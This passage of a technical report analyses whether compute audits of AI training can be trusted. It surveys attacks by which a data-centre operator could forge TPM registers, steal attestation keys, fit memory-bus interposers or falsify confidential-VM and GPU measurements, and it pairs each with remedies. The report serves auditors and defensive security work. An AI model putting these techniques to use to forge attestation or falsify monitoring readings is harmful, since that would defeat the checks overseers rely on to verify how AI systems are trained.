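It still needs network taps or attested network cards. Without an independent record of the traffic between servers, a developer could invent a consistent set of digests for a training run that never happened. Neither device would capture the traffic between GPUs in the same server.

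The researchers list 13 open problems. The riskiest is producing a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass for a model with at least a million parameters. If that is fundamentally infeasible, they would have to redesign the protocol.

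## Whether the machine's owner can defeat a trusted platform module

Most ways of measuring compute from outside the host are still years from routine use, so an audit held soon would have to rely on chips inside the operator's machines. Trusted platform modules (TPMs) are already common, but manufacturers designed them mainly to protect a machine's owner, such as from a thief with a stolen laptop or an intruder who has changed the software. In a compute audit, the adversary may be the owner, who knows every password and decides whether to install security updates.

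In *OSLO*, a 2007 paper on starting computers securely, Kauer pointed out that the Trusted Computing Group, an industry body, does not claim to protect against hardware attacks. Kauer warned that this matters wherever the owner is untrusted. The example at the time was copy protection for films and music.

Known attacks target the registers, the signing keys or the link between the TPM and the processor. If the registers hold false values, a genuine TPM signs a false statement about the host. An operator with a stolen or counterfeit key can sign any statement without the TPM. An operator who controls the link can change what the TPM receives.

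### Forging the registers

Only a reset removes an unwanted digest from a PCR. A reset is safe as long as resetting the TPM also restarts the host and returns control to trusted code. If an operator can reset the TPM alone, the operator's software keeps running and can send the TPM the approved digests in the right order. The operator can read those digests in the event log.

In the earlier toy example, a host with a dishonest monitoring agent ends up with 755 in its register. After a reset, its software can send the approved digests 412, 305 and 778, which bring the register to 416. The auditor then receives a quote with a valid signature, the right nonce and the approved value. The TPM will also let the host use any signing key reserved for approved software.

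Kauer found the first such flaw in July 2004. Software could reset a version 1.1 TPM by changing one bit in a control register. This feature had been added for maintenance. The flaw did little harm because no product used those chips for attestation. Kauer also reset other TPMs by interfering with their electrical reset lines, and presumed that this would work on any similar chip.

*A Bad Dream* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2018) showed how to reset newer TPMs without touching the hardware. A TPM loses power when a computer sleeps, so the operating system first tells it to save its registers. Under the older TPM 1.2 standard, a chip that woke without a saved state would not work until the machine restarted. TPM 2.0 let the chip start again with empty registers and left the firmware to take "corrective action", which the standard did not specify. An administrator could therefore skip the save,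 wake the machine and fill the empty registers with the approved digests.

All six TPM 2.0 machines tested, including models from Intel, Dell, Gigabyte and ASUS, allowed the reset, but none of the five TPM 1.2 machines did. On one Gigabyte machine, two registers ended up with wrong values because its event log listed digests that the firmware had never sent to the TPM. Intel and Dell were preparing firmware patches when the paper appeared. An auditor could also require the operator to disable the sleep state, since a training server does not need to sleep.

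*TPM GPIO fail* (2024) described another software-only reset, this time for discrete TPMs on Intel machines. The TPM's reset signal comes from a multi-purpose pin on Intel's chipset, and the operating system can take control of that pin. The boot firmware can prevent this by locking the pin's settings before the operating system starts, but the researcher hadn't found a device that did so correctly. *GPIO locking is broken on Kaby Lake and possibly other platforms* (Kukri, 2025) reported that the lock still didn't work on many boards supported by coreboot, an open-source firmware project.

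Intel did not assign the flaw a number in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, and said its guidance to computer makers already covered the lock. It also declined to protect a boot mode in which malicious firmware could use the same reset, because an attacker with physical access can defeat a discrete TPM anyway. That reasoning makes sense for a laptop, but in an audit the hands-on operator always has physical access.

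Werling and colleagues demonstrated the physical version in 2025 with no special equipment beyond a few cables costing at most $5. They forged the registers of a Lenovo laptop and a desktop with an ASRock motherboard, both with Infineon TPMs, in under ten minutes each. They started each machine with their own copy of Linux, reset the TPM and supplied the digests of a normal Windows start. The TPM then released the key to the encrypted disk.

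The experiment did not include remote attestation, but the result applies to it because a TPM uses the same registers to release a disk key, allow the use of a signing key or produce a quote. The main remedy for disk encryption, which Werling and colleagues recommend, is to add a PIN or password. This stops a thief who doesn't know it, but it wouldn't protect attestation from a dishonest operator, who would type it in.

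At ten minutes per machine, the running example's 1,250 hosts would take one technician about 208 hours, or five weeks' work, and the operator would have to repeat the procedure on a host whenever it restarted. A software-only reset could run on every host at once.

These resets increase the reset count in the quote, so an auditor should ask the operator to explain any increase. On a large cluster the operator could blame a crash, but the auditor could compare the increases with job records and other evidence of when hosts restarted.

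### Changing the code that measures first

An operator can also forge the register values by altering the first code in the chain. On an HP laptop, Kauer changed a single bit in the firmware so that it sent nothing to the TPM, and the registers still held their starting values when the next software loaded. Chevalier and colleagues describe a later attack by other researchers in which a 51-byte change made modified firmware report the digest of the genuine version.

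Signed firmware updates and hardware protection for the first code that runs at startup make the firmware harder to change, but researchers have found flaws in several manufacturers' signature checks and in Boot Guard, Intel's hardware protection.

A dynamic root of trust, which starts a new chain of measurements while the machine is running, avoids much of the problem. After an ordinary reset, PCR 17 contains all ones. Only a special processor instruction sets it to zero, and the TPM then immediately adds the digest of the code that the processor is about to run, so resetting the TPM alone can't produce the same value. Kauer proposed a dynamic root of trust as the remedy for both resettable TPMs and untrustworthy firmware.

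Han and colleagues nevertheless defeated one implementation, Intel's open-source tboot program, which measured its own code but not some of the data that determined which functions it called. An administrator could change that data before the machine went to sleep, then forge the TPM's register values when it woke. The attack worked with either TPM version, although few of the test machines could run tboot. The tboot project has adopted the researchers' patch.

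### Stealing or counterfeiting the signing key

A stolen attestation key is worse than a false register value because the operator no longer needs the TPM. With the key, the operator can use a program on any computer to answer the auditor with invented register values and whatever reset count the auditor expects.

In 2017, researchers disclosed ROCA, a flaw in Infineon's code for generating RSA keys. The prime numbers behind each key had a recognisable structure, so anyone with the public key could work out the private one. The researchers estimated that this would cost about $20,000 to $40,000 in rented computing for a 2,048-bit key. At that rate, stealing 1,250 keys would cost at least $25 million. Infineon released updated firmware, but owners also had to replace the flawed keys.

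TPM-FAIL, published in 2019, took much less computation to exploit. In some TPMs, signing time varied slightly with secret numbers in the calculation. An attacker who timed many signatures could recover an elliptic-curve signing key, in as little as four minutes on Intel's firmware TPM. The flaw also affected a discrete chip from STMicroelectronics. Both companies released firmware updates. *TPMScan* (2024) cites ROCA and TPM-FAIL as serious flaws that appeared despite thorough and expensive security certification.

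In 2023, researchers in Berlin used brief voltage disturbances to take over the security processor that runs AMD's firmware TPM, exposing everything the TPM stored, including its keys. They needed two to three hours with the machine and demonstrated the attack on Zen 2 and Zen 3 processors. A PIN gave little protection because the attacker could read the TPM's secrets directly. The flaw is in code permanently fixed in the chip, so fully fixing it requires new hardware.

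Other flaws come from the sample code that the Trusted Computing Group publishes to help manufacturers build TPMs. AMD's *TPM Reference Implementation* describes one from 2025 that affected AMD's firmware TPMs and could let an attacker read data stored in the TPM or make the TPM unavailable. In August 2026, the group disclosed two more that are directly relevant to attestation. Both affect every version of the code up to 2025, and an attacker needs only administrator rights to exploit them.

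One attack defeats the enrolment challenge, which is meant to prove that a new attestation key is inside the certified TPM. Trusted Computing Group's *TPM 2.0 Improper Object Slot Reuse* (2026) explains that a vulnerable TPM can treat a key loaded from outside as one of its own objects. The certification service then approves a counterfeit key whose private half the operator holds.

Auditors can close this gap without waiting for a patch by enrolling keys through a different method, in which the TPM signs a statement about the new key. The statement contains two identifiers that match only if the key came from outside the TPM, so the service can reject any key whose identifiers match.

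The second flaw leads to the same result through timing. A vulnerable TPM's decryption time varies slightly with the message, so an operator who sends it many requests can gradually decrypt the challenge. Trusted Computing Group's *TPM 2.0 RSA OAEP Timing Side-Channel Vulnerability* (2026) advises verifiers to stop trusting RSA endorsement keys and use elliptic-curve ones instead. If a TPM can't be updated, the verifier can set a reply deadline too short for the attack. After an update, the verifier should revoke the old attestation keys and certify new ones, because a counterfeit certified before the update would still look genuine.

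CERT Coordination Center's *TCG TPM 2.0 reference code found vulnerable to information leakage* (2026) listed AMD and Intel as affected. As of 12 August, 31 of the 37 organisations on its list had an unknown status, including the TPM makers Infineon, Nuvoton and STMicroelectronics. According to AMD's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Reference Code Errata*, AMD began sending fixes to computer makers in May. The errata's main list of affected EPYC server processors includes only the entry-level 4004 and 4005 series.

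Switching to elliptic curves would not protect a log from future quantum computers. In August 2026, the Trusted Computing Group published requirements for calling a TPM "PQC-ready", meaning that it supports the necessary post-quantum algorithms, or "PQC-upgradable", meaning that an update could add them. Buyers can ask for evidence that a TPM meets these requirements, but the group's certification program was still being planned, according to Help Net Security's *New TCG guidance gives buyers a way to test PQC-ready TPM claims* (2026).

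### Attacking the link to the processor

An attacker who listens to the exposed wires between a discrete TPM and the processor can capture a disk key as the TPM releases it. Werling and colleagues price suitable equipment at from $10 for a small microcontroller to $1,499 for a professional analyser. HP says the attack can take less than a minute.

Listening to traffic between the host and the TPM doesn't by itself help an operator forge a quote, because the signing key never leaves the TPM and the register values aren't secret. An interposer is more dangerous because it can replace the digest of a dishonest agent with the approved digest before it reaches the TPM. The Open Source Firmware Conference (2024) listed the TPM Genie device among the well-known examples of this attack. Unlike a brief reset, an interposer has to be in place each time the host starts, so an inspector who opens a random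 sample of machines has some chance of finding one.

HP's answer, TPM Guard, encrypts the link and ties the TPM to one machine, so the chip won't release its secrets if someone moves it to another. HP developed it with AMD and Intel, planned to deliver it as a firmware update in July 2026 and hopes to make it an industry standard, according to ITPro's *It’s not a good look for the PC ecosystem as a whole*. The company previously relied partly on a switch that detects when a laptop's cover is removed, but a training session at a 2025 security conference taught people how to disable it. Similar seals or sensors that an auditor relies on could be defeated too.

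Encryption protects the messages on the link, but it doesn't prevent a reset, which is triggered by an electrical signal or a loss of power. Once the TPM has restarted, software on the host can send it the approved digests through a new encrypted connection, which is authentic because it links the real processor to the real TPM.

Linux can make a TPM reset detectable by tying its encrypted sessions to a secret that changes with each reset, so that sessions from before the reset fail. But Werling and colleagues point out that an attacker who controls the operating system can turn this feature off.

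### Discrete or firmware TPMs

Much of the industry regards discrete TPMs as the most secure kind because they resist probing and are certified by independent laboratories. They also keep their secrets out of the main processor, which runs far more software and can fail in more ways.

In May 2026, AMD disclosed a flaw in some EPYC server processors that could let an administrator run code on AMD's security processor (AMD, 2026). AMD's firmware TPMs run on the same kind of security processor, so taking over that processor could expose the TPM's keys without anyone opening the machine. AMD has been supplying patches.

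Werling and colleagues disagree, arguing that firmware TPMs offer fundamentally fewer practical opportunities for attack, though they acknowledge the voltage attack on AMD. A firmware TPM has no exposed link and no reset line of its own, so the cheapest attacks on discrete chips don't apply. ROCA and TPM-FAIL also weaken the case for certification, since both affected certified discrete chips.

In November 2026, Werling, Prein and colleagues weakened the case for firmware TPMs by showing, in *Hello Again*, that part of a firmware TPM's security still depends on a chip outside the processor. Discrete TPMs have their own permanent memory, but firmware TPMs encrypt their permanent data and store it in the motherboard's flash memory, next to the boot firmware. An attacker can't read or edit the data, but may be able to save a copy and restore it later.

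The researchers tried this on nine computers. Seven detected the old copy, but two AMD desktops accepted it. Many newer machines guard against the attack with a counter in the flash chip that can only go up, and the researchers found two ways round it:

- Flash chips from Winbond reveal the key that authenticates the counter when an attacker briefly disturbs their power supply. The attacker can then forge the counter's value.
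- AMD's security processor tells the counter to go up but doesn't check that it did. An interposer can block the instruction and report success.

They used these flaws to guess PINs on two laptops, restoring the old data whenever the TPM was about to lock them out. This cut the longest time needed to guess a six-digit disk-encryption PIN from 19 years to 20 days.

In a compute audit, the same weakness could also affect the TPM counter used to detect missing log heads. If an operator saved the TPM's data when the counter was at 8,200 and restored it when the counter reached 8,640, a log with only 8,200 heads would match the counter and appear complete. The researchers rolled back the count of failed PIN attempts rather than a log counter, but a firmware TPM stores both in the same data. Restoring that data does not forge the PCRs or reveal the signing keys.

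Fixes are planned for only some machines. AMD plans to release patches between November 2026 and February 2027, according to the Russian-language news report *Откат чипа флеш-памяти сдвинул худший перебор 6-значного PIN BitLocker*. Winbond is evaluating the problem but has given no date. The researchers suggest that Intel return to an older protection, which doesn't need the flash chip and resisted their simple rollback test. Microsoft is raising the recommended minimum length of its login PIN, but a longer PIN doesn't help an audit.

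Even after this work, the researchers consider the move to firmware TPMs a real improvement, though the external counter partly undoes it. That seems right for a compute audit. If the operator can touch the hardware, a firmware TPM is the better choice for the registers because a discrete one is so easy to reset. The auditor should keep the latest log heads outside the company and use the TPM's counter only as a second check. If the operator has no physical access, either type can work as long as its firmware is current and, for a discrete TPM, the reset pin is locked.

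*TPMScan* describes a third type, the integrated TPM, which is dedicated hardware inside the processor package. This design also removes the exposed link, but that doesn't help if the permanent data is still stored outside the package. Microsoft's Pluton, a separate security core inside some processors, relies on the same flash counter, and Werling and colleagues expect their attack, which exploits AMD's missing check, to work on Pluton too.

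Nearly all of these experiments used laptops, desktops and small computers, not AI servers. An auditor would need separate tests of the server model in question, though one set could cover a large cluster of identical machines.

### Which adversaries can use these attacks

All four adversaries can carry out any attack that needs only administrator rights. A late intruder gains the least from such an attack, because log heads already deposited with an outsider still protect the old readings. An honest operator will install patches that shut an intruder out, but a dishonest one has a reason to keep the old firmware. The auditor should therefore check the TPM's firmware version, which the TPM can report in a signed statement. On rented servers, an honest cloud provider can install the patches itself.

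| Attack | Guarantee lost | Who can use it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset during sleep (2018) | The registers show what the host loaded | All four | Patch the firmware or disable sleep |
| Software reset of a discrete TPM on Intel machines (2024) | The registers show what the host loaded | All four | Lock the reset pin in the boot firmware |
| Physical reset of a discrete TPM (shown again in 2025) | The registers show what the host loaded | Hands-on operator | Use a firmware TPM or a dynamic root of trust |
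| Altered first measuring code | The registers show what the host loaded | Hands-on operator; the others if the machine accepts unapproved firmware | Protect that code in hardware |
| ROCA (2017) | Only the TPM can use its signing key | Anyone with the public key and enough money | Update the firmware and replace the keys |
| TPM-FAIL (2019) | Only the TPM can use its signing key | All four | Update the firmware and replace the keys |
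| Voltage faults in AMD's security processor (2023) | The TPM's keys and stored data are secret | Hands-on operator | Use a newer chip design |
| Flaws in the TPM sample code (August 2026) | A certified attestation key belongs to a real TPM | All four | Update the firmware, change how hosts enrol and reissue certificates |
| Listening on the link | Data on the link is secret; quotes remain sound | Hands-on operator | Encrypt the link |
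| Interposer on the link | The TPM receives the digests that the host sent | Hands-on operator | Authenticate the link or use a firmware TPM |
| Rollback of a firmware TPM's stored data (November 2026) | The log counter never goes down | Hands-on operator | Patch AMD's firmware, replace Winbond's chips and deposit log heads outside |

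## Whether the machine's owner can defeat confidential computing

Confidential virtual machines avoid the cheapest attacks on discrete TPMs, because the processor itself measures the software and arranges for the attestation report to be signed. But the virtual machine's data is still stored in ordinary memory modules on the motherboard, and anyone who can open the server can reach the wires that lead to them. Researchers have forged attestation reports for both Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, and on AMD's processors they have done so without touching the hardware.

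### Two gaps in memory encryption

Intel and AMD both encrypt a confidential virtual machine's memory *deterministically*, so the same data at the same address always gives the same ciphertext. Someone monitoring the memory bus can therefore recognise a repeated value without decrypting it. For example, if a monitoring agent keeps its latest utilisation reading at one address, and 40% is encrypted there as 9C51, then the reading is 40% whenever 9C51 appears at that address.

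An operator already knows its own utilisation, but it is not supposed to know the signing keys. A program that computes a digital signature often looks up values in a small table, and the private key determines which ones. An observer who can tell which entries the program looks up can gradually work out the key.

The encryption also lacks *freshness*, so the processor can't check whether the data it reads back is the latest version. If the agent overwrites a stored value of 18% with 40%, but an attacker stops the new value from reaching the memory module, the old ciphertext stays there and decrypts correctly to 18%. Restoring an old copy of a log creates the same problem, because the old copy's tags are all still valid.

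Intel's older protection for PCs had neither gap, but it covered much less memory. *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, reports that the change to deterministic encryption came with an increase in protected memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte.

### Tampering with the memory wires

The BadRAM attack (2024) made two addresses refer to the same place in memory, so an attacker could use one to change data that the processor was protecting at the other. This bypassed AMD's table of memory ownership and let the attacker forge attestation (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, *FABRICKED*, 2026). Intel and AMD responded with firmware that checks for duplicate addresses when a server boots.

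Later attacks used interposers placed between the processor and a memory module.

| Attack | Cost of equipment | Memory type | Effect on memory traffic | What the researchers forged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (September 2025) | About $1,000 | DDR4 | Records it | Intel SGX quotes |
| Battering RAM (September 2025) | Under $50 | DDR4 | Redirects it | AMD SEV-SNP attestation |
| TEE.fail (October 2025) | Under $1,000 | DDR5 | Records it | Intel SGX and TDX quotes |
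| DDRop (September 2026) | $159 | DDR5 | Discards selected writes | The software measurement in Intel TDX reports |

Intel's SGX (Software Guard Extensions) protects a single program instead of a whole virtual machine. The Intel program that signs TDX quotes runs inside SGX.

Battering RAM evaded the new boot-time checks by creating duplicate addresses only after the server had booted (Keysight, 2025). Like WireTap, it works only on older servers with DDR4 memory. Current servers use DDR5, so TEE.fail and DDRop are more relevant to an AI data centre.

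### TEE.fail and stolen signing keys

The "TEE" in TEE.fail stands for *trusted execution environment*, the general term for a protected area such as a confidential virtual machine. Earlier researchers had put the cost of recording a server's memory traffic at about $170,000. Chuang and colleagues recorded it with second-hand laboratory equipment, tweezers and a soldering iron. The attacker also needs control of the host's operating system to steer the right data through the one memory channel the equipment can record. The attack takes about 15 minutes, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an article by a developer of blockchain systems.

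Intel's notice about the attack, *TEE.fail* (2025), names its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors. The researchers extracted the key that certifies a machine's quote-signing key from a fully updated Intel machine. With it, they could certify their own signing keys and forge any SGX or TDX quote on any computer. One forged quote contained nonsensical software measurements and still passed verification at Intel's highest trust level.

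An operator with such a key wouldn't need a confidential virtual machine. The operator could run an agent that halves every compute reading and give the auditor a quote that lists the approved agent, with the right nonce and any log head it chose.

On AMD's Zen 5 processors, the researchers instead extracted a signing key that an ordinary cryptographic library was using inside a confidential virtual machine. AMD's Ciphertext Hiding feature was on, but it hides encrypted memory only from the hypervisor, not from someone recording signals on the memory bus. In a compute audit, the monitoring agent might sign its readings with such a key. An operator who stole it could sign false readings, and a genuine attestation report would still link the key to the approved agent.

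TEE.fail also undermined NVIDIA's GPU attestation, without needing the GPU's own key. SecurityWeek notes that NVIDIA's scheme uses the confidential virtual machine as its trust anchor. If the operator can forge the virtual machine's quote, the verifier can't tell whether approved software collected the GPU's evidence and encrypted the connection to that GPU.

Chuang and colleagues took genuine evidence from a GPU in a different computer and presented it as their own. They then ran a programming notebook and the front end of a language model without any protection, and NVIDIA's attestation still passed. Intel's composite attestation would probably not prevent this, because it would combine the genuine GPU evidence with a forged quote that also looks genuine.

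Such an attack mainly undermines the audit's utilisation figure. Each GPU still signs with its own key, so an operator can't claim GPUs it doesn't have. But the auditor loses the evidence that an approved agent recorded what those GPUs were doing.

### DDRop and false software measurements

TEE.fail's equipment had to slow the memory down, which an alert verifier might notice. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) built a small board that runs at full DDR5 speed and takes minutes to install. Its $159 cost covers only parts and assumes that ten are built. After one visit to install the board, an attacker who controls the host's software can carry out the rest of the attack remotely.

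The board drops selected memory writes without the processor detecting it. On Intel TDX, the attacker can use this to keep old data of their choice in the tables that determine which memory each virtual machine can use. The attacker's virtual machine can then access any address in the server's memory.

The researchers used this to replace the software measurement of a virtual machine they controlled with that of a legitimate one. The processor then issued a valid report containing the false measurement. The signature was authentic, and no key leaked. In the earlier toy example, an image with the digest 120 would get a genuine report that lists 778.

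They also read another virtual machine's memory by switching it into debug mode. Each attempt had a 50% chance of working, and they could restore the original data afterwards so that the victim's attestation looked normal. The attack worked only in TDX's default mode. A stricter mode, *cryptographic integrity*, prevents tampering between virtual machines that use different keys, but it doesn't stop attackers from forging the measurement of their own virtual machine. It therefore gives some protection to a cloud customer worried about a hostile host but little to an auditor, because the operator under audit would be falsifying its own virtual machine.

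The effect on AMD's SEV-SNP is more limited, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*. For the 1,250 hosts in the running example, the parts would cost about $200,000, far less than 10,000 GPUs.

### Forging reports with software alone

Fabricked, which Schlüter and colleagues disclosed in April 2026, needs no physical access. The attacker must control the hypervisor and the motherboard's boot firmware, but AMD designed SEV-SNP to be safe even then.

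When SEV-SNP starts, AMD's security processor writes the first version of the memory-ownership table. The researchers' modified firmware left the chip's internal routing unlocked, which let them divert those writes before they reached memory. The security processor still reported a successful start. Once they controlled the table, the researchers gave a modified virtual machine the software measurement of an approved one, and the security processor signed it. The attack worked every time on the Zen 5 server they tested.

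The researchers also turned on debug mode in a virtual machine that had already passed attestation. In 1,006 trials, this took an average of 1.97 attempts and 1.59 milliseconds. A verifier who rejects reports with the debug flag on would have missed the change, because the report was accurate when the processor signed it.

In *StackWarp*, Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues (2026) also attacked virtual machines that had not been tampered with at startup. AMD's processors can run two threads on one core, a feature called simultaneous multithreading. A hypervisor on one thread could shift the *stack pointer* of a confidential virtual machine on the other. The stack pointer marks where a program keeps its current data and the address it will return to, so shifting it can make the program skip a check or run different code. The researchers recovered a private key from one faulty signature, bypassed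 the password for remote logins, gained administrator rights and ran their own code in the kernel.

The attestation report for such a virtual machine would be correct, because the approved agent was present at launch and the host takes the agent over only afterwards. AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* rates the flaw as low or medium severity, depending on the scoring system, but Zhang and colleagues say it fully breaks the virtual machine's integrity. An auditor should go by the researchers' description, because a host that controls the agent can make it report anything.

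StackWarp needs only control of the hypervisor, which an early intruder or a developer renting whole servers may have. Fabricked also needs modified boot firmware. Cloud providers restrict what firmware customers can install, so the most likely attacker is an operator that owns its machines.

More attacks followed the patch for Fabricked. In *BREAKFAST*, Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde (2026) made the security processor change the chip's internal settings, and forged attestation on Zen 4 and Zen 5. *Mior* (2026), published in September, diverts the security processor's traffic to an attacker-controlled device. The start-up checks still pass, and the attacker can forge valid reports. *SKYFALL* leaks a confidential virtual machine's data through the processor's cache. The Hacker News covered it in November in *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026).

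Schlüter and colleagues couldn't run similar tests on Intel's processors because Intel doesn't document the relevant checks. They cite a review in which Google found no weakness in how TDX handles hostile firmware but complained about missing specifications and source code. It is hard to know whether Intel's design is stronger here or just harder to study.

### Reading the patch level from a report

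AMD released patches for StackWarp from June 2025 and for Fabricked in November and December 2025, both before public disclosure. An SEV-SNP report includes version numbers for the processor's security firmware and its microcode, the lowest-level built-in instructions. A verifier can reject reports with version numbers below the minimums, which are listed in hexadecimal in AMD's StackWarp notice and, for Fabricked, in AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026).

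| AMD server processor | Minimum firmware version for the Fabricked fix | Minimum microcode version for the StackWarp fix |
|---|---|---|
| EPYC 7003 (Zen 3) | 1D, with mitigation bit 4 | DE or 47, depending on the model |
| EPYC 8004 (Zen 4) | 1C | None listed |
| EPYC 9004 (Zen 4) | 1C | 56, 51 or 1B, depending on the model |
| EPYC 9005 (Zen 5) | 5 | 51 or 4E, depending on the model |

Fabricked can falsify the software measurement but not these numbers, because the report's signing key depends on them. Turning off simultaneous multithreading also prevents StackWarp, and the report records whether the virtual machine's policy allows multithreading.

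Some patches leave weaker evidence in the attestation report. In August 2026, AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) disclosed a physical attack that could let an attacker run their own code on the security processor. AMD marks the fix with a single bit in the report's platform information, and on the EPYC 7003 series the update did not change the boot loader's version number. An operator who had already taken over the security processor might be able to set that bit falsely.

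A version check also can't establish whether old reports are trustworthy. If an auditor re-examines a training run from early 2025, every report will show unpatched firmware, whether or not anyone exploited it. No version number can show that a machine is safe from TEE.fail or DDRop. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that a microcode update can't change how its processors encrypt memory.

### The vendors' threat model

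Intel and AMD both exclude attackers with physical access from their *threat models*, which state which attackers a product is meant to resist. Intel said that TEE.fail did not change this position. AMD announced in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no fix, and it had already taken the same view of Battering RAM in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*. Both companies also consider DDRop out of scope. AMD did patch the physical attack on its security processor, but called this an extra precaution.

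For an ordinary cloud customer, the exclusion is defensible. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes how the technology separates the roles of running the chip, securing it and controlling the data. A bank that rents a confidential virtual machine controls the data, while a cloud provider runs the chip and has good reason to keep outsiders away from it. Google's data centres, for example, have armed guards, biometric locks and six layers of access control. De Meulemeester and colleagues point out that an attacker could still bribe or plant a technician, tamper with servers during delivery, or use legal powers to demand access. But these methods involve other people, who might reveal the attack.

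None of that applies to a developer that is being audited in its own data centre. The developer runs the chips, controls the data and pays the guards, and it can give a technician as long as necessary with each server. The auditor therefore needs to check the same attacker that Intel and AMD exclude.

Some blockchain networks already face this problem because they let anyone contribute a server, in any location, if it passes attestation. Chuang and colleagues showed that a dishonest server owner in BuilderNet, a network that processes millions of dollars a month for Ethereum, could extract its secrets and trade ahead of other users without detection. Much like a developer with its own data centre, these server owners have a financial reason to cheat and no one watching the hardware.

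If the developer rents its servers from an independent cloud provider, the vendors' argument holds again. A developer with only software access can't fit an interposer, so the auditor can rely on current firmware and the provider's physical security, as long as the provider isn't helping the developer.

### Remedies when the owner is under audit

The thorough remedy is memory protection with both integrity and freshness. Integrity alone isn't enough, since DDRop can still forge a software measurement in TDX's stricter mode, which lacks freshness. To provide both, the processor would keep a tree of digests over its memory, much like the Merkle tree in a log, and store the top digest inside the chip. If someone restored an old value, it would no longer match the top digest. Maintaining the tree is slow, because one terabyte divided into 64-byte blocks needs a binary tree with 34 levels, and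 each write changes a digest at every level. More branches per node and caching on the chip reduce the work, but Chuang and colleagues say that combining such guarantees with large memories needs more research.

Software can hide some patterns in the meantime, for example by mixing random data into secrets before storing them. TEE.fail recommends such countermeasures but says they would probably be expensive, according to The Hacker News. They wouldn't stop DDRop, which doesn't need to recognise any secret.

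The interposer is hard to detect. Battering RAM passed checks at boot by activating only after they finished, and DDRop removed the slowdown that could reveal an interposer. An electronic check would have to run throughout training and cover every memory channel.

Physically inspecting the servers may work better, at least against DDRop. The board has to stay in place while the falsely attested virtual machine runs, because removing it means switching the server off. In the running example, the operator has to hide 52% of the computing, and so would need boards in at least 52% of the hosts. An inspector who opened five hosts at random would have a 97% chance of finding at least one board, if the visit was a surprise and the inspector could recognise the board. Inspection is less useful against TEE.fail, because the operator can steal a key before training and put the equipment away.

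Guarded sites address both attacks, but the guards have to answer to someone other than the operator. The auditor also needs to know that a report came from the guarded site. At the time of *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a TDX report from Google's cloud contained no signature from Google about the machine's location, so someone could run Google's published firmware on a server at home and get a report that looked the same. Intel had designed a *platform ownership endorsement*, in which the company that houses a server signs a statement that it controls the machine, but the necessary tools weren't yet available. Such a statement would be valuable from an independent cloud provider, but less so from a developer that houses its own servers, because the developer is the party under audit.

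The auditor could limit the use of stolen keys by keeping a register of each host's processor and rejecting quotes from any other. A key from a second-hand server would then be useless, and the operator would have to attack the registered hosts. At 15 minutes each, extracting keys from all 1,250 would take one technician about 313 hours, or eight weeks' work. That would hinder an intruder, but the owner could do it at modest expense. The register therefore works best combined with independent guards who protect the servers from the day they're registered.

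Revocation means verifiers stop accepting a stolen key. A factory reset can also give an Intel server a new identity, which invalidates endorsements of the old one. An auditor could supervise a reset just before training, which would make any key stolen earlier useless. But the processor would be as vulnerable as before, so the operator could extract the new key once the auditor had left.

Revocation also depends on someone discovering the theft, and recording memory traffic leaves no trace on the server for a later check to find. If the auditor learns that a key leaked but not when, every quote since the last supervised reset is in doubt. Deposited log heads still protect the readings from later changes, but the readings may have been false from the start. Verifiers can't sensibly revoke every vulnerable processor, because TEE.fail affected nearly all the server TEEs on sale when Chuang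 and colleagues tested it. With DDRop there is no stolen key to revoke, so an auditor who found one of the boards would have to reject the host and everything it had reported since the last inspection.

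## Whether an authentic reading is a true one

A signed reading of 18% utilisation can be false even if the signing keys never leave their chips, the registers record exactly what the host loaded, and every signature is genuine. The driver could have given the approved agent a false value, an attacker could have taken over the agent after it loaded, or the attestation could have come from another machine.

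### Which links the evidence covers

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) studies attestation on an H100 by intercepting messages between NVIDIA's software and the GPU. The GPU's report contains 64 records, none of which is a compute reading. Each record holds a digest of a component such as firmware or configuration.

The confidential virtual machine has full rights to configure the GPU it uses, so anyone who takes over the virtual machine also undermines the GPU's protection. Evidence about the driver's code therefore has to come from the host. A utilisation reading passes through several stages, and the evidence for each is different.

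| Link | Evidence available today | How the reading could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Work on the tensor cores | None | The operator chooses the work and the number format |
| Counter on the GPU | A certificate that the GPU is genuine | The counter measures something other than what the auditor needs |
| GPU firmware | Digests that the GPU signs | The approved firmware has a flaw |
| Connection between GPU and driver | Encryption, in confidential mode only | Outside that mode, host software can interfere |
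| Driver | A digest from a TPM or confidential virtual machine, if the host has one | An attacker changes the driver in memory |
| DCGM and the monitoring agent | The same kind of digest | An attacker takes over either program after it loads |

Confidential mode turns off the H100's tensor-core counters, so an auditor can't have both the counter readings and the mode's full encryption at once. A reply in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *Is "CC mode = on" available?* describes a separate "devtools" mode that makes the counters available but doesn't provide full encryption.

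Gu and colleagues found that, even in confidential mode, the H100 encrypted the contents of the driver's calls to the GPU's control processor but not all the bookkeeping around them, so host software could repeat, reorder or drop calls. An operator might be able to suppress a request for a reading this way, but not change the value in the reply. On Blackwell systems, confidential mode also encrypts the traffic between GPUs, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). This protects the training data and the model but doesn't give the auditor a signed reading.

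Power readings for a whole server often come from its baseboard management controller, a small separate computer with its own firmware. A quote about the host's boot software doesn't by itself cover that firmware, so an attested agent could receive a false power figure and record it unchanged.

### Accurate counters and the wrong quantity

Sheinberg, Gupta and Li (2026), in *Plenty of Room in the Middle*, ran an endless loop on an A100 for 20 seconds at a time, varying how many of the GPU's 108 processor blocks it used. DCGM's figure tracked the fraction of blocks in use. A loop running on all 108 would therefore bring the figure close to 100% without training a model or multiplying any matrices.

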